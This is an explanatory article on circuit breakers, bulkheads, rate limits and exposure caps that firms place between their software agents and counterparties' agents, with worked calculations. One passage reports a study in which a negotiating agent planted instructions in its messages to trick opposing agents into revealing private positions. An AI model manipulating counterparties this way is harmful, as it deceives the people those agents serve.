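# Circuit breakers and bulkheads between different firms' software agents

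## What are circuit breakers and bulkheads, and why would firms use them on each other's agents?

In software engineering, a circuit breaker stops one program from calling another once the calls start to fail. After a pause, it lets a few calls through to test whether the other program has recovered. A bulkhead reserves a fixed share of a program's resources for each program it deals with, so that none of them can use up the others' shares. A rate limit caps how many requests, or how much value, one outside party may send in a given time. Engineers developed these devices mostly for services inside a single company.

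Firms have begun to let software agents buy, sell and negotiate for them. An agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts and transacts for a firm with little step-by-step human direction. A firm whose agent deals with another firm's agent has to plan for the other agent slowing down, flooding it with requests or sending nonsense. The firm can put its own circuit breaker, bulkhead and rate limit between itself and each counterparty (the other firm, or that firm's agent) without anyone's permission. When every firm does this, nobody is responsible for the combined effect.

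### How one slow service takes down its callers

A large website is usually made up of several programs. The program that answers a customer calls others for the price, the stock level and the delivery date, and those may call more. *Application Resilience Engineering and Operations at Netflix with Hystrix* (Christensen, 2013) describes a Netflix interface that received more than two billion calls a day and made about six outgoing calls for each. The more services a request needs, the more likely it is to fail, even if each service is very reliable. If a request needs thirty services and each works 99.99% of the time, all thirty work at once only 99.7% of the time, which means more than two hours of failure a month.

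That sum holds only if each failure stays where it began, and slowness in particular tends to spread. A server has a limited number of threads. In the simplest design, each thread handles one request at a time and sits idle while it waits for a reply. If a dependency stops replying, more and more threads wait on it until none is free. The server then fails even customers whose requests don't need that dependency.

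The outdoor retailer REI had this trouble at its checkout, and REI's *Integrating Hystrix Circuit Breakers For Reliability and Performance* gives a simplified calculation. One server has 50 threads. Each order takes 200 milliseconds of the server's own work plus two consecutive calls to a service run by another division of the company. Each call takes 400 milliseconds on average, so an order occupies a thread for one second and the server can complete 50 orders a second. It needs to complete only 10. When the other service goes down, each call hangs for about 4,900 milliseconds, an order takes ten seconds, and the same 50 threads complete only 5 orders a second. The queue then grows by five orders every second until customers give up or the server runs out of resources. A shorter time limit on the calls would free threads sooner, but it would also cut off calls that were about to succeed,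 because one call in a hundred took almost five seconds even in normal operation.

Christensen showed a real incident of the same kind at Netflix. The median response time of a back-end system rose from under 100 milliseconds to over 1,000, the slowest tenth of calls took more than ten seconds, and the web servers in front eventually rejected over 80% of requests. Engineers call this a cascade, or cascading failure. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines it as a failure that grows over time through positive feedback, in which the failure of one part makes the others more likely to fail.

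Callers often add to the feedback because programmers like to retry failed calls. The software engineer Michael Nygard argued against this in his 2008 slides, *Failure Comes in Flavors*. He pointed out that faults tend to last for minutes or hours, so an immediate retry will almost certainly fail too. It also ties up the caller for longer and adds load to the other service at the worst possible time.

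### What each device does about it

The circuit breaker is named after the electrical device that cuts the current before an overloaded wire starts a fire. *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) gives a now-standard description. The programmer wraps the risky call in a small piece of code that counts failures. Once the count reaches a threshold, the breaker trips, and from then on the caller gets an immediate error and no call is sent. A breaker is closed while calls pass, open while it refuses them, and half-open while it tests whether the service has recovered. Tripping the breaker frees the caller's threads from waiting and reduces the load on the struggling service. With the breaker open, an order in REI's example takes only the server's own 200 milliseconds, so the 50 threads could complete 250 orders a second.

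The 250 depends on REI's customers still being able to check out without the missing data, though with a poorer experience. Many other calls can't be skipped. If a retailer's breaker cuts off its only supplier, for example, the website stays fast, but the retailer has no stock coming. Fowler suggests workarounds, such as queuing a card authorisation for later or showing slightly out-of-date data, and Nygard warns that these may require a change in business rules.

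Bulkheads are the walls that divide a ship's hull, so that a hole floods only one compartment. Nygard's example has two services, Foo and Bar, which both rely on a third, Baz. A surge of demand in Foo, or bad code there, can use up all of Baz's capacity and take Bar down. If Baz's operators split it into two pools, one for each caller, Foo can exhaust only its own pool. The drawback is that Foo can't use idle capacity in Bar's pool when it needs more. Callers can build bulkheads too. Netflix's interface had about 40 separate pools of 5 to 20 threads each, according to Christensen, so that a slow dependency could fill only its own pool.

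A rate limit applies all the time, whether or not there is any sign of failure. Retailers are already building something close to it for shopping agents. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reported that Walmart planned to launch Agent Profiles in November 2026, which would let a customer cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order personally. The cap limits how much a faulty agent can spend before a person notices.

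### From a book to the network

Most programmers learned about circuit breakers and bulkheads from *Release It!* (Nygard, 2007), which drew on years of work in web operations. One of Nygard's clients, an online retailer, lost a million dollars for every hour its site was down. Fowler credits Nygard with popularising the circuit breaker. "Popularising" is probably the right word, since the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker doubts that the idea started with the book (*Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*).

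Netflix turned the patterns into a code library, Hystrix, and released it to the public in late 2012. Wrapping a call in Hystrix gave it a circuit breaker, a time limit and a fallback answer. Hystrix also gave each dependency a separate pool of threads (InfoQ, 2012). According to Netflix's project notes, the purpose was to isolate access to remote systems and third-party libraries. Netflix has since stopped active development of Hystrix and shifted its attention to limits that adjust to an application's measured performance instead of preset limits.

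By then the breaker was moving out of the application. Envoy, which came from the ride-hailing firm Lyft, is a proxy, a separate program that runs beside each application and carries its traffic. According to its documentation, Envoy has two advantages over a library: it works with applications in any programming language, and operators can upgrade it across a whole company without touching the applications. Bilgin Ibryam of Red Hat, in *It takes more than a Circuit Breaker to create a resilient application* (2017), expected that programmers would very soon not need to build a breaker into every service. Moving the breaker into a proxy matters more for dealings between firms than the library did, because a proxy can stand at the edge of a firm's systems. The firm can then put a breaker in front of an outside agent whose code it can't read or change.

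### Retailers, suppliers and carriers

Firms already use circuit breakers on calls to each other's services. In *Improved Production Stability with Circuit Breakers*, the cloud platform Heroku described putting them on its calls to Amazon's storage service, where a request would sometimes hang for 28 seconds. eBay's *Application Resiliency Using Netflix Hystrix* gives the example of a shop that uses an outside payments processor. When the processor slows down, the shop's breaker opens. Customers learn of the problem immediately, and the processor has time to recover while the breaker sends it one test request at regular intervals. However, both examples involve conventional services, which do the same narrow job for every customer.

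Now suppose agents do both the buying and the selling in a market. Many retailers each run a buying agent. The buying agents order from three suppliers, each with its own selling agent. Before a selling agent confirms an order, it books transport with a carrier's agent. No retailer deals with a carrier directly. A retailer can trip its breaker against a supplier, and a supplier can trip one against a carrier. A supplier can also limit how many orders it takes from any one retailer. Each firm chooses its own thresholds.

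Parts of this market already exist. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reported that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI at scale to negotiate binding terms with suppliers. Firms would want automatic cut-offs on such dealings partly because they happen so fast. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026) reported that agents are cutting the time for supply-chain decisions from days to minutes. At that pace, a bad pricing rule could affect hundreds of orders before anyone reads the first. A firm also has to know whose agent it is cutting off. Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, has said the retailer will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for.

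### What changes at the boundary between firms

Inside one company, somebody can usually see all the breakers. Hystrix came with a dashboard that showed successes, failures and timeouts in near real time, and operators could use it to change settings or cut off a dependency by hand. REI's web team could not make the other division fix its slow service, but both belonged to the same company. Separate firms have no common operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, finds that no single organisation has reach over the whole system and that each governs only its own agents. Nygard noticed a small version of the problem in 2008, when he wrote that bulkheads between organisations need some governance to settle whose work comes first. If a supplier recovers but a retailer's breaker stays open, the supplier can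 do little except ask the retailer to close it.

Firms also can't see what their counterparties depend on. A buying agent may find that a supplier's agent has become slow, but it can't tell that the supplier is waiting for a carrier, or that all three of the buyer's suppliers use the same carrier. Some of this opacity is deliberate. Google's published specification for Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers exchange messages, lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that agents can work together without revealing their internal memory, proprietary logic or tools, which protects data and intellectual property. A breaker therefore has to rely on outward signs, such as delays, errors and the content of replies.

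Firms also have competing interests. A program that backs off from an overloaded service inside its own company helps its employer, but a retailer that backs off from an overloaded supplier may leave the last of the stock to a competitor. The supplier may prefer to hide that it is overloaded. Agents may also manipulate each other. PYMNTS's account of AI procurement describes an MIT-led study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one of the high performers planted instructions in its messages to trick opposing agents into revealing their private positions. Hystrix's engineers had little reason to plan for this kind of manipulation, though the study was a competition with no real goods at stake, and warm agents did better in it than ruthless ones.

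Probably the hardest difference to handle is that an agent can be wrong while it appears healthy. Suppose a retailer orders 40 bottles and the supplier's agent promptly confirms 40 cases, in the correct format and with a valid price. A breaker that counts errors and timeouts records a success. Ordinary software can also return bad replies, and Christensen warned that protection against network failures "only moves the problem" if the reply then breaks the application that receives it. With agents, however, the bad reply may break nothing, and the next agent acts on it. A survey of medical agents, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), describes how one agent's error becomes another agent's trusted input and compounds along the chain. In the retail example, the supplier's agent would then book a truck for 40 cases, and the carrier's agent would see a normal booking.

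### Containment or amplification

One response is to apply the breaker to the whole market. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automated monitoring of an entire economy of agents for warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between them. Tiered interventions would range from rate limits on particular agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes a similar proposal and compares it to stock market trading halts. Both schemes need a body that can see across firms and has the power to stop them. The retailers, suppliers and carriers have no such body, so each will decide when to trip its own breakers using the evidence it has.

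Suppose one carrier's agent slows down, which slows the selling agent of a supplier that relies on it. On the optimistic view, local breakers contain the damage. The retailers stop waiting for that supplier and carry on with the rest of their business. The supplier has fewer requests to handle while it recovers, and the retailers resume normal requests once their test calls succeed. No firm needs to understand the whole chain for this to work. Nygard writes in his slides, without qualification, that "Circuit Breakers prevent Cascading Failures".

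The rival view is that the same breakers amplify the failure. Brooker complains that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one, and here many retailers may cut off a supplier that could still fill most of its orders. Their business then moves to the other two suppliers, which may slow down in turn and trip more breakers. The market could fragment, with healthy firms unable to reach each other and losing deals that would otherwise have gone through, even though every breaker worked as its owner had set it to.

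## How does a circuit breaker decide to open and to close?

A circuit breaker keeps a short record of recent calls to one counterparty and applies a few fixed rules to it. The three states are much the same in every library, but the numbers firms put into the rules vary widely and are hard to get right. The e-commerce company Shopify warns in its tuning guide that a slightly misconfigured breaker is as bad as none.

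### What makes it trip

While the breaker is closed, it passes every call and records the outcome. It counts only the outcomes within a recent window, so that old failures drop out. Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the manual for a popular Java library, describes windows that cover either the last N calls or the last N seconds.

The breaker needs a threshold, which can be a count or a rate. Shopify's *Semian*, an open-source library, uses a count, such as three errors within ten seconds. Three errors matter much more in five calls than in 10,000, so other libraries use a rate. But a rate is unreliable when there are few calls. *Circuit Breakers, Discovery, and API Gateways in Microservices* (Montesi and Weber, 2016) gives example settings in which the breaker trips if 5% of the calls in the last 60 seconds have failed. With those settings, a single failure would trip the breaker for a retailer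 that makes 20 or fewer calls a minute.

Resilience4j requires a minimum number of calls before it calculates a failure rate. If the minimum is ten, the breaker stays closed even if the first nine calls all fail. The default minimum is 100, which suits a busy website, but a buying agent that sends a supplier ten orders a day would need ten days to reach it.

Somebody also has to define what counts as a failure. By default, Resilience4j counts every error. It treats a call as slow only after a minute, and slowness alone trips the breaker only if every call in the window is slow. Semian's component for web requests ignores replies that report a server error unless the programmer configures it to count them, so a supplier's agent could return "internal error" repeatedly without tripping the breaker. A retailer would have to exclude "out of stock" from the failure count, because it is a proper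 answer even though the order fails.

### A ten-minute outage

Suppose a retailer's buying agent sends one supplier's agent a request every two seconds and gives up on any that goes unanswered for four seconds. The retailer's breaker tracks the last 20 calls and opens when half have failed. It stays open for 60 seconds, then sends one test call at a time and closes after three successes in a row.

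At noon the supplier's agent stops replying. The request sent at 12:00:00 times out at 12:00:04, the next at 12:00:06, and the tenth at 12:00:22. The record now holds ten failures and ten earlier successes, so the breaker trips. An eleventh request, sent before the breaker tripped, times out two seconds later. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* warns that if each late failure like this restarts the timer, the breaker may never test whether the service has recovered.

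For the next minute, the buying agent gets an immediate error on each of its thirty requests to this supplier and can order elsewhere. At 12:01:22 the breaker becomes half-open and lets one request through. That request times out at 12:01:26, and the breaker opens for another minute. The cycle repeats every 64 seconds. The ninth test goes out at 12:09:54 and fails at 12:09:58. The supplier recovers at 12:10:00, but the retailer doesn't find out until its next test at 12:10:58. That request succeeds, as do the next two, and the breaker closes just after 12:11:02.

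Over the whole outage, 20 requests waited four seconds each, or 80 seconds in total. Without a breaker, about 300 requests would have waited, for a total of 20 minutes, and the supplier would have received all of them. But in the 58 seconds after the supplier recovered, the breaker refused 29 requests that the supplier could have answered.

The half-open state reduces the time lost to waiting on a failing service. *Napkin Problem 11* (2020), from Napkin Math, a newsletter by an engineer who helped to introduce breakers at Shopify, describes a cruder breaker that closes again after 15 seconds and needs three new failures to trip. With a five-second time limit, each worker (a copy of the program that serves customers) spends 15 seconds waiting for every 15 seconds of useful work, so the site runs at about half its capacity. If one failed test were enough to reopen the breaker, the worker would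 wait only five seconds in every 20, and the site would keep three quarters of its capacity.

### How long to stay open

A longer open time means less waiting on failed tests but a slower return once the counterparty recovers. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* advises matching the open time to how long the service is likely to take to recover, but a retailer can only guess this for a supplier whose systems it can't inspect. The breaker can instead start with an open time of a few seconds and lengthen it if the tests keep failing. Semian can start at one second and double the time after each failed test, up to a maximum. If the supplier in the example had been down for only 25 seconds, a breaker with these settings would have reached it again at 12:00:30, and the one with a fixed open time not until 12:01:22.

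An overloaded service's error reply can include how long callers should wait before trying again, and Microsoft suggests that a breaker could trip immediately and stay open for that long. There is little reason to doubt the figure when both sides belong to the same company, but a separate supplier may have a reason to understate it if it wants its customers back early.

Some breakers replace the timer with a health check, a special request to find out whether a service can take more work. *Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) notes that the response can take account of the other services that the service depends on. Health checks would be useful between firms because a test call is normally a real request, which for a buying agent may be a real order. If the order times out, the retailer doesn't know whether the supplier accepted it and may buy the same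 goods twice. A health check avoids this risk, but it tests only what the supplier's programmers chose to check.

### Shopify's 42 data stores

One breaker wastes little time on tests, but a server may have dozens. Shopify's worked example has a worker with two threads that uses 42 separate Redis data stores, each behind its own breaker. All 42 stores are down. Every time the breakers' open time runs out, each of them sends a test call, and a thread has to wait for it to fail. This formula reproduces both of Shopify's published results:

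extra capacity needed = (failing services × time limit on a test call) ÷ (open time × threads)

At first the time limit on a test call is 0.25 seconds and the open time is two seconds. The tests take 42 × 0.25 = 10.5 seconds of waiting per cycle, or 5.25 seconds for each of the two threads. Each thread gets only two seconds of useful work between rounds of tests. The worker therefore needs 263% extra capacity (5.25 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.63), for a total of about 3.6 times what it normally has. It is effectively down, even though every breaker is working correctly.

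Shopify then changed two numbers. In normal operation 99% of Redis requests finished within 50 milliseconds, so a test call could have a time limit of 0.05 seconds. The open time went up to 30 seconds. The waiting falls to 42 × 0.05 = 2.1 seconds per cycle, or 1.05 seconds per thread, and 1.05 ÷ 30 is 3.5%, which Shopify rounds to 4%. The same formula shows what each change does alone:

| Open time | Tests limited to 0.25 s | Tests limited to 0.05 s |
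|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 263% | 53% |
| 30 seconds | 17.5% | 3.5% |

Shopify wanted to stay below 30%, and the longer open time alone would have achieved that. Shortening the limit from 0.25 to 0.05 seconds reduces the minimum open time needed to meet the target from 17.5 to 3.5 seconds. But with the shorter limit, a store that has just restarted may answer too slowly and fail a test that it would have passed a minute later.

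A smaller example in the same guide agrees with the formula, although its percentage uses a different denominator. Three services fail, each test takes a second, and the breakers stay open for five seconds. Shopify puts the waste at 37%, which is three seconds out of an eight-second cycle. The formula divides the same three seconds by the five useful ones, which gives 60% extra capacity.

The formula leaves out the number of errors that trips the breaker and the number of successes that closes it, because during a long outage a single failed test reopens the breaker. Shopify originally included the number of successes and later corrected the equation. The error threshold does matter at the start of an outage, because every breaker must record that many errors before it trips. With 40 stores, a one-second limit and a threshold of three, Shopify estimates that this stage takes at least two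 minutes.

Agents built on language models may take many seconds to reply, so testing whether they have recovered requires more capacity. Suppose a retailer deals with 12 suppliers, allows 20 seconds for a test, and has two threads. If all 12 suppliers fail, an open time of one minute requires 200% extra capacity, and reducing that to below 30% would require an open time of 400 seconds. Programs that can do other work while they wait for a reply avoid most of this need for extra capacity, and a firm designing an agent today would probably choose that approach.

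### Why breakers trip when they shouldn't

A lower threshold makes the breaker trip sooner but also causes more false trips. Shopify estimates that if a service normally fails 0.1% of the time and the threshold is three failures, the chance of a false trip is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion.

That is the chance that three particular calls all fail, but a busy window contains many sets of three. With 100 calls in the window, the chance of at least three failures is about 0.015%. With 1,000 calls it is 8%, so a breaker that counted errors in ten-second windows would trip falsely every couple of minutes.

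These figures still assume that each call fails independently of the others, but real errors tend to share a cause. Suppose a retailer sends a supplier ten requests a second, and once a day the network between them drops out for one second. Ten requests fail together and the breaker trips. The average error rate is only about 0.001%, far below Shopify's 0.1%, yet the breaker trips falsely every day. Semian has a setting that counts all the errors within a chosen interval as one, but a real outage then takes longer to trip the breaker, since three errors must fall in three separate intervals.

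Small samples cause false trips too. Suppose a supplier's agent is failing a quarter of its requests, and its customers' breakers trip when at least half of recent calls have failed. A retailer whose breaker looks at the last 20 calls has a 1.4% chance of tripping on any one check, while one whose breaker looks at the last four has a 26% chance. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, Brooker simulated a service with 100 independent clients, each with its own breaker that blocked retries but let first attempts through. The breakers began to trip at about half the failure rate he expected, and at an even lower rate when he spread the same traffic over 1,000 clients. Small retailers would therefore tend to cut off a struggling supplier before large ones do, because they have fewer recent calls to judge by.

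The same can happen inside one firm. Semian keeps a separate record for each worker, so ten copies of a buying agent would each have to detect an outage separately. Shopify decided against sharing the record across a cluster of servers because the shared store could itself fail.

In *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts*, Barot and Borkhatariya (2026) accidentally tested breakers that tripped far too easily. They were testing a program that picks breaker settings automatically, and they had entered thresholds as fractions where the library expected percentages. Breakers meant to trip at failure rates of 20% to 80% therefore tripped at 0.2% to 0.8%. In one test, the service behind the breaker failed 4% of calls, but the breaker's refusals raised the failure rate for users' requests to 94.5%. The monitoring data still looked excellent, because refused calls never reached the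 point where the program measured delays and errors. A firm that measures only the calls its breakers let through could miss the same kind of failure.

After they fixed the error, 16 of their 30 combinations of settings still made more than half of all requests fail in at least one test, always because the breaker was too strict. When the fault itself changed every five minutes, no fixed setting suited both phases. The adaptive program scored better on the experimenters' combined measure of speed and errors, but the default settings lost fewer requests. The tests ran on one laptop with artificial faults, so the percentages won't carry over to real services, but the direction of the results agrees with Brooker's simulation.

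Semian now includes an experimental breaker that can refuse some calls and let the rest through. It learns the normal error rate and refuses a larger share of calls as errors rise further above it. Its equation balances when the refused share equals *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), where *d* is the current error rate minus the normal one. With errors 20 percentage points above normal, the breaker would refuse a quarter of calls, and at 50 points it would refuse all of them. A supplier that could still fill most of its orders would then still receive most of its customers' requests.

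### How much success is enough to close

One successful test is weak evidence that a service has recovered. In Shopify's example, a service still fails 90% of calls, so a breaker that closes after one success has a 10% chance of closing too early at each test. Requiring three successes in a row lowers the chance to 0.1%. This again assumes that calls are independent, but three tests sent within a second of each other may all fall in the same brief period when the service happens to work. Spacing them out would make them better evidence.

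Resilience4j uses a rate here as well. By default it lets ten test calls through and closes if fewer than half fail. A service that randomly fails half its calls has a 38% chance of closing the breaker under this rule, compared with 12.5% under a rule that requires three successes in a row. But a strict rule can keep out a healthy counterparty. A supplier that succeeds 99% of the time would fail a rule that requires ten successes in a row on about one attempt in ten.

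The breaker can also restore traffic gradually. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), an AI agent prefers tools with lower scores, and a tool's score rises when it fails. The breaker closes after a successful test, but the score falls only over several more successes, so a tool that has just recovered doesn't get all its work back immediately. A retailer with three suppliers could likewise send a recovered one a few small orders first. A gradual return would matter more if many retailers' breakers closed at the same moment.

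### A timer or a person

In all these designs the breaker closes without human help, but EU financial regulation forbids that for one type of failure. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit how many times a strategy can execute repeatedly. When a strategy reaches the limit, the trading system must shut off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, adds in its supervisory guidance that traders should not be able to override such a block on their own, and that risk and compliance staff should take part in any change to the limit.

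Timers are normal in other parts of the same markets. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, describes exchanges that pause trading for a few seconds after a sudden price move and for a few minutes after a larger one. The exchange then collects new orders and restarts at a set time. For repeated executions, however, FIA recommends a human reset, probably because a pause can give a price time to settle but won't fix a faulty program.

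The same distinction applies to agents. An overloaded supplier may well recover within a minute, and a timer with test calls will detect it. If the supplier's agent has been confirming cases when the retailer ordered bottles, waiting doesn't help, and the next test call may look normal. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates responses that let an agent carry on, such as retrying, from those that stop it, such as escalation, and argues that the choice should depend on the failure and its possible effects. An error that the agent can undo may justify a retry. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, the breaker opens after an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same item or repeatedly attempts forbidden actions, and hands the incident to a person. *Distributional AGI Safety* would let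 a halted market of agents resume full operation only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained.

However, people are slow to respond. In the ten-minute outage the breaker tripped after 22 seconds, before most staff would have read an alert, so a person could realistically control only the restart. The breaker refuses about 600 requests if that person takes 20 minutes to respond, and 14,400 if it trips at night and nobody looks for eight hours. False trips add to the workload. A firm with 500 counterparties and one false trip a month for each would have about 17 cases a day to review. Nearly all would be harmless, so its staff might soon approve restarts without checking.

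A reasonable compromise is to let a timer handle recovery from delays and ordinary errors, but require a person to step in after several trips in an hour or after any failure that may have moved money or goods. Microsoft recommends a manual override that lets an administrator close a breaker early or force it open. Resilience4j has a forced-open state that lasts until someone ends it. The breaker collects no data in that state, so that person has to look elsewhere for signs of recovery.

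The firm also has to decide who may use the override. FIA says when a broker uses a kill switch to stop a customer's automated trading, the customer should not be able to reverse it. By the same reasoning, a buying agent shouldn't have permission to close a breaker that a person has opened, because being instructed to fill an order gives it a reason to close the breaker.

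## How do bulkheads and rate limits bound what one counterparty can do?

A circuit breaker can't trip until it has evidence of a fault. In the ten-minute outage, collecting that evidence took 22 seconds, and if a supplier's agent promptly confirms the wrong goods, the breaker may never detect the fault. Bulkheads and rate limits apply to healthy and faulty counterparties alike, so they are already in force when a fault begins. But the firm has to decide in advance how much each counterparty may use.

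### Sizing a bulkhead

Suppose a retailer's server sends one supplier 50 requests a second, and each occupies a thread for 0.2 seconds. In an hour the server sends 180,000 requests, which take up 36,000 seconds of thread time. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so on average ten threads are busy with this supplier. Engineers call the general rule Little's law:

requests in progress = requests per second × seconds per request

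Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, showed that Little's law requires a steady state but few other assumptions. Requests can arrive irregularly, and the service can answer them in any order. A retrospective, *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, argues that the law is also numerically exact over a finite period of observation, and a firm can only observe its traffic for a finite period.

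If the supplier slowed to ten seconds per request, the same traffic would occupy 500 threads, ten times as many as REI's server had. A cap of 20 threads prevents this, because the retailer's server refuses any request that would need a twenty-first. Little's law still holds if the rate counts only admitted requests, so with 20 threads at ten seconds each, the server admits two requests a second and the other 48 get an immediate error. If the server has 200 threads, 180 stay free for everything else, however slow the supplier becomes.

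The cap is 20 instead of ten because ten is an average, and requests tend to bunch. *Sizing, Danish Style* (Nygard, 2008) sizes thread pools with the mathematics the Danish engineer Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. If requests arrive at random and ten are in progress on average, Erlang's formula predicts that a pool of ten threads would refuse 21% of them. A pool of 20 would refuse about one in 500. Christensen used a rougher method at Netflix, multiplying 30 requests a second by 0.2 seconds each to get six threads, then adding some "breathing room" to reach ten.

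A long queue in front of the pool is a poor substitute for more threads. Christensen pointed out that a queue of 100 can leave a hundred incoming requests blocked on one dependency, and saw little reason for a queue longer than five or ten.

### The token bucket

A bulkhead limits how many requests are in progress, but it does little to restrain a counterparty that sends faulty requests quickly. If the supplier's agent replies in 0.2 seconds, a retailer's faulty buying agent could use its 20 threads to place 100 orders a second, and a rate limit is needed to stop it.

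The simplest rate limit counts requests and resets the count every minute. With a limit of 20 a minute, an agent could send 20 orders at 11:59:59 and another 20 a second later. A token bucket avoids this by adding tokens at a steady rate, up to a fixed maximum, and using one for each request. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* lists three ways to treat a request that arrives when there are too few tokens: delay it, drop it, or mark it, often for lower-priority handling.

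Suppose a bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three seconds, or 20 a minute. The bucket is full when a retailer's agent starts to send an order every second. The first order leaves three tokens. When the sixth order arrives five seconds later, the bucket holds only two thirds of a token, so the supplier refuses the order. From then on, one order in three gets through. Over any period, the number of accepted orders can't exceed the size of the bucket plus the tokens added during the period. For five minutes, the limit is 4 + 100 = 104 orders.

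Companies that sell access to language models already limit their customers this way. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can cause errors. The limits apply to a customer's whole organisation, so a customer can't get a higher limit by running more agents.

A firm also has to choose what to count. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* sets separate limits on requests and on the amount of text going in and coming out. Google's *Handling Overload* recommends measuring the processor time requests use, because some requests need far more than others and the mix changes over time. Internet networks cap the number of routes they accept from a neighbouring network. For orders, the obvious unit is money, since a limit of 20 orders a minute doesn't cap the size of each order.

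Per-customer limits don't bound what all the customers do together. Fifty retailers, each within a limit of 20 orders a minute, can send a supplier 1,000 a minute. In Google's example, a service has 10,000 processors, but the quotas of its four largest customers add up to 13,000. The service's owner is relying on them not to reach their limits at the same time. Customers usually don't, but they could if one supplier broke down and all its customers turned to another.

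### Throttling at the caller

Refusing requests also takes work. Google warns that a server can become overloaded even when it spends most of its processor time on refusals. Google's solution is for callers to hold back some requests themselves. Each caller keeps two counts for the last two minutes: the requests it wanted to make, and those the server accepted. It then refuses each new request with this probability:

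rejection probability = max(0, (requests − K × accepts) ÷ (requests + 1))

Google usually sets K to 2. If a caller attempted 1,000 requests and the server accepted 300, the probability is (1,000 − 600) ÷ 1,001, or about 40%. If demand stays the same, the caller then sends about 600 requests every two minutes, and the server accepts 300 and refuses the rest. A breaker set to trip at 50% failures would have opened and refused all 1,000, including the 300 that the server could have handled.

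With K at 1.1, the caller would refuse 67% of requests, and the server would refuse only one for every ten it accepted. Google generally prefers 2 despite the extra work, because callers that send more requests find out sooner when the server has recovered. Even if the server accepts nothing, the formula gives a refusal probability of 1,000 ÷ 1,001, so about one request in a thousand still gets through. These requests test whether the server has recovered, so the caller needs no half-open state.

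The rule is designed for overload, where the server can accept about 300 requests whether it receives 600 or 1,000. Google counts the requests that the server accepts, whether or not they succeed. If the retailer instead counted only successful orders, the rule would work badly with a supplier's agent that fails 70% of the requests it receives. The 600 requests would produce 180 successes, so the retailer would send 360 in the next two minutes, then 216, and soon almost none.

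Callers also need enough traffic for the counts to be informative. Google says the method may not work well for clients that call only sporadically, and a buying agent that places ten orders a day would usually have an empty two-minute record. Envoy's *Admission Control* applies a version of the rule in a proxy and lets every request pass when traffic is below a set rate. It also caps the rejection probability.

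Google could build this rule into both its servers and their callers. A supplier can't make a retailer install it, so the supplier still needs its own limit.

### Shuffle sharding

A rate limit doesn't help if a single request can do the damage. Amazon Web Services' *Shuffle Sharding* describes a "poison request" that triggers a bug and brings down the server that receives it. The caller then tries the next server, which also goes down, and so on until none is left.

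One remedy is to divide the servers among the customers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a service with eight workers. If the service splits them into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to a pair, a poison request can take down only two workers, but every customer assigned to that pair, about a quarter of the total, loses service.

Shuffle sharding assigns customers to overlapping pairs instead. Eight workers form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 different pairs. (The earlier AWS post gives 56, which counts each pair twice.) Suppose one customer's requests disable both of its workers. If the service assigns pairs at random, another customer's chances are:

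| Workers shared with the bad customer | Pairs | Chance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 4% | No service |
| One | 12 | 43% | Service from the other worker |
| None | 15 | 54% | No effect |

The 43% keep their service only if their software retries on their other worker and that worker has spare capacity. The chance that two customers share all their workers falls quickly as the number of workers grows. AWS developed the method for Route 53, its service for looking up Internet addresses, to limit the effect of attacks that flood one customer's domain with traffic. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each domain, which gives about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers.

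This protection weakens as the number of bad customers rises. With eight workers, two bad customers on separate pairs disable four workers and therefore 6 of the 28 pairs. Three disable six workers and 15 pairs, more than half. *SFQ* (Brooker, 2026) states the same assumption, that isolation is strong if only a small share of customers are noisy. Its scheme gives each customer a small set of queues, puts each request in the shortest of them, and changes the sets from time to time so that no customer shares queues with a noisy one for long. This suits floods of requests, but with poison requests each change would give the bad customer new servers to bring down.

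A supplier could run eight copies of its selling agent and assign two to each of four retailers. A retailer whose messages made an agent hang would block only its own two copies. But if all eight relied on the same stock database, a request that locked the database would still stop them all.

### From threads to dollars

The same reasoning can limit how much money a firm loses to a faulty counterparty. Until the breaker opens, the loss is at most:

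order rate × detection time × value per order

If a retailer's agent places 20 orders a minute, each worth $500, with a supplier that will never deliver, and the breaker takes five minutes to open, the retailer can lose 20 × 5 × $500 = $50,000. The token bucket's initial burst of four orders would add $2,000.

An exposure cap limits the total value of a firm's unsettled deals with one counterparty. With a cap of $10,000, the agent has to stop after 20 orders, one minute in and four minutes before the breaker opens. The loss can't exceed the smaller of the two bounds. The cap matters most for faults that nobody notices quickly. If detection takes eight hours overnight, the first bound rises to $4.8 million, but the cap still limits the loss to $10,000. Some toolkits for building agents now include limits of this general kind. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), for example,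 includes bulkheads, circuit breakers and a daily budget cap.

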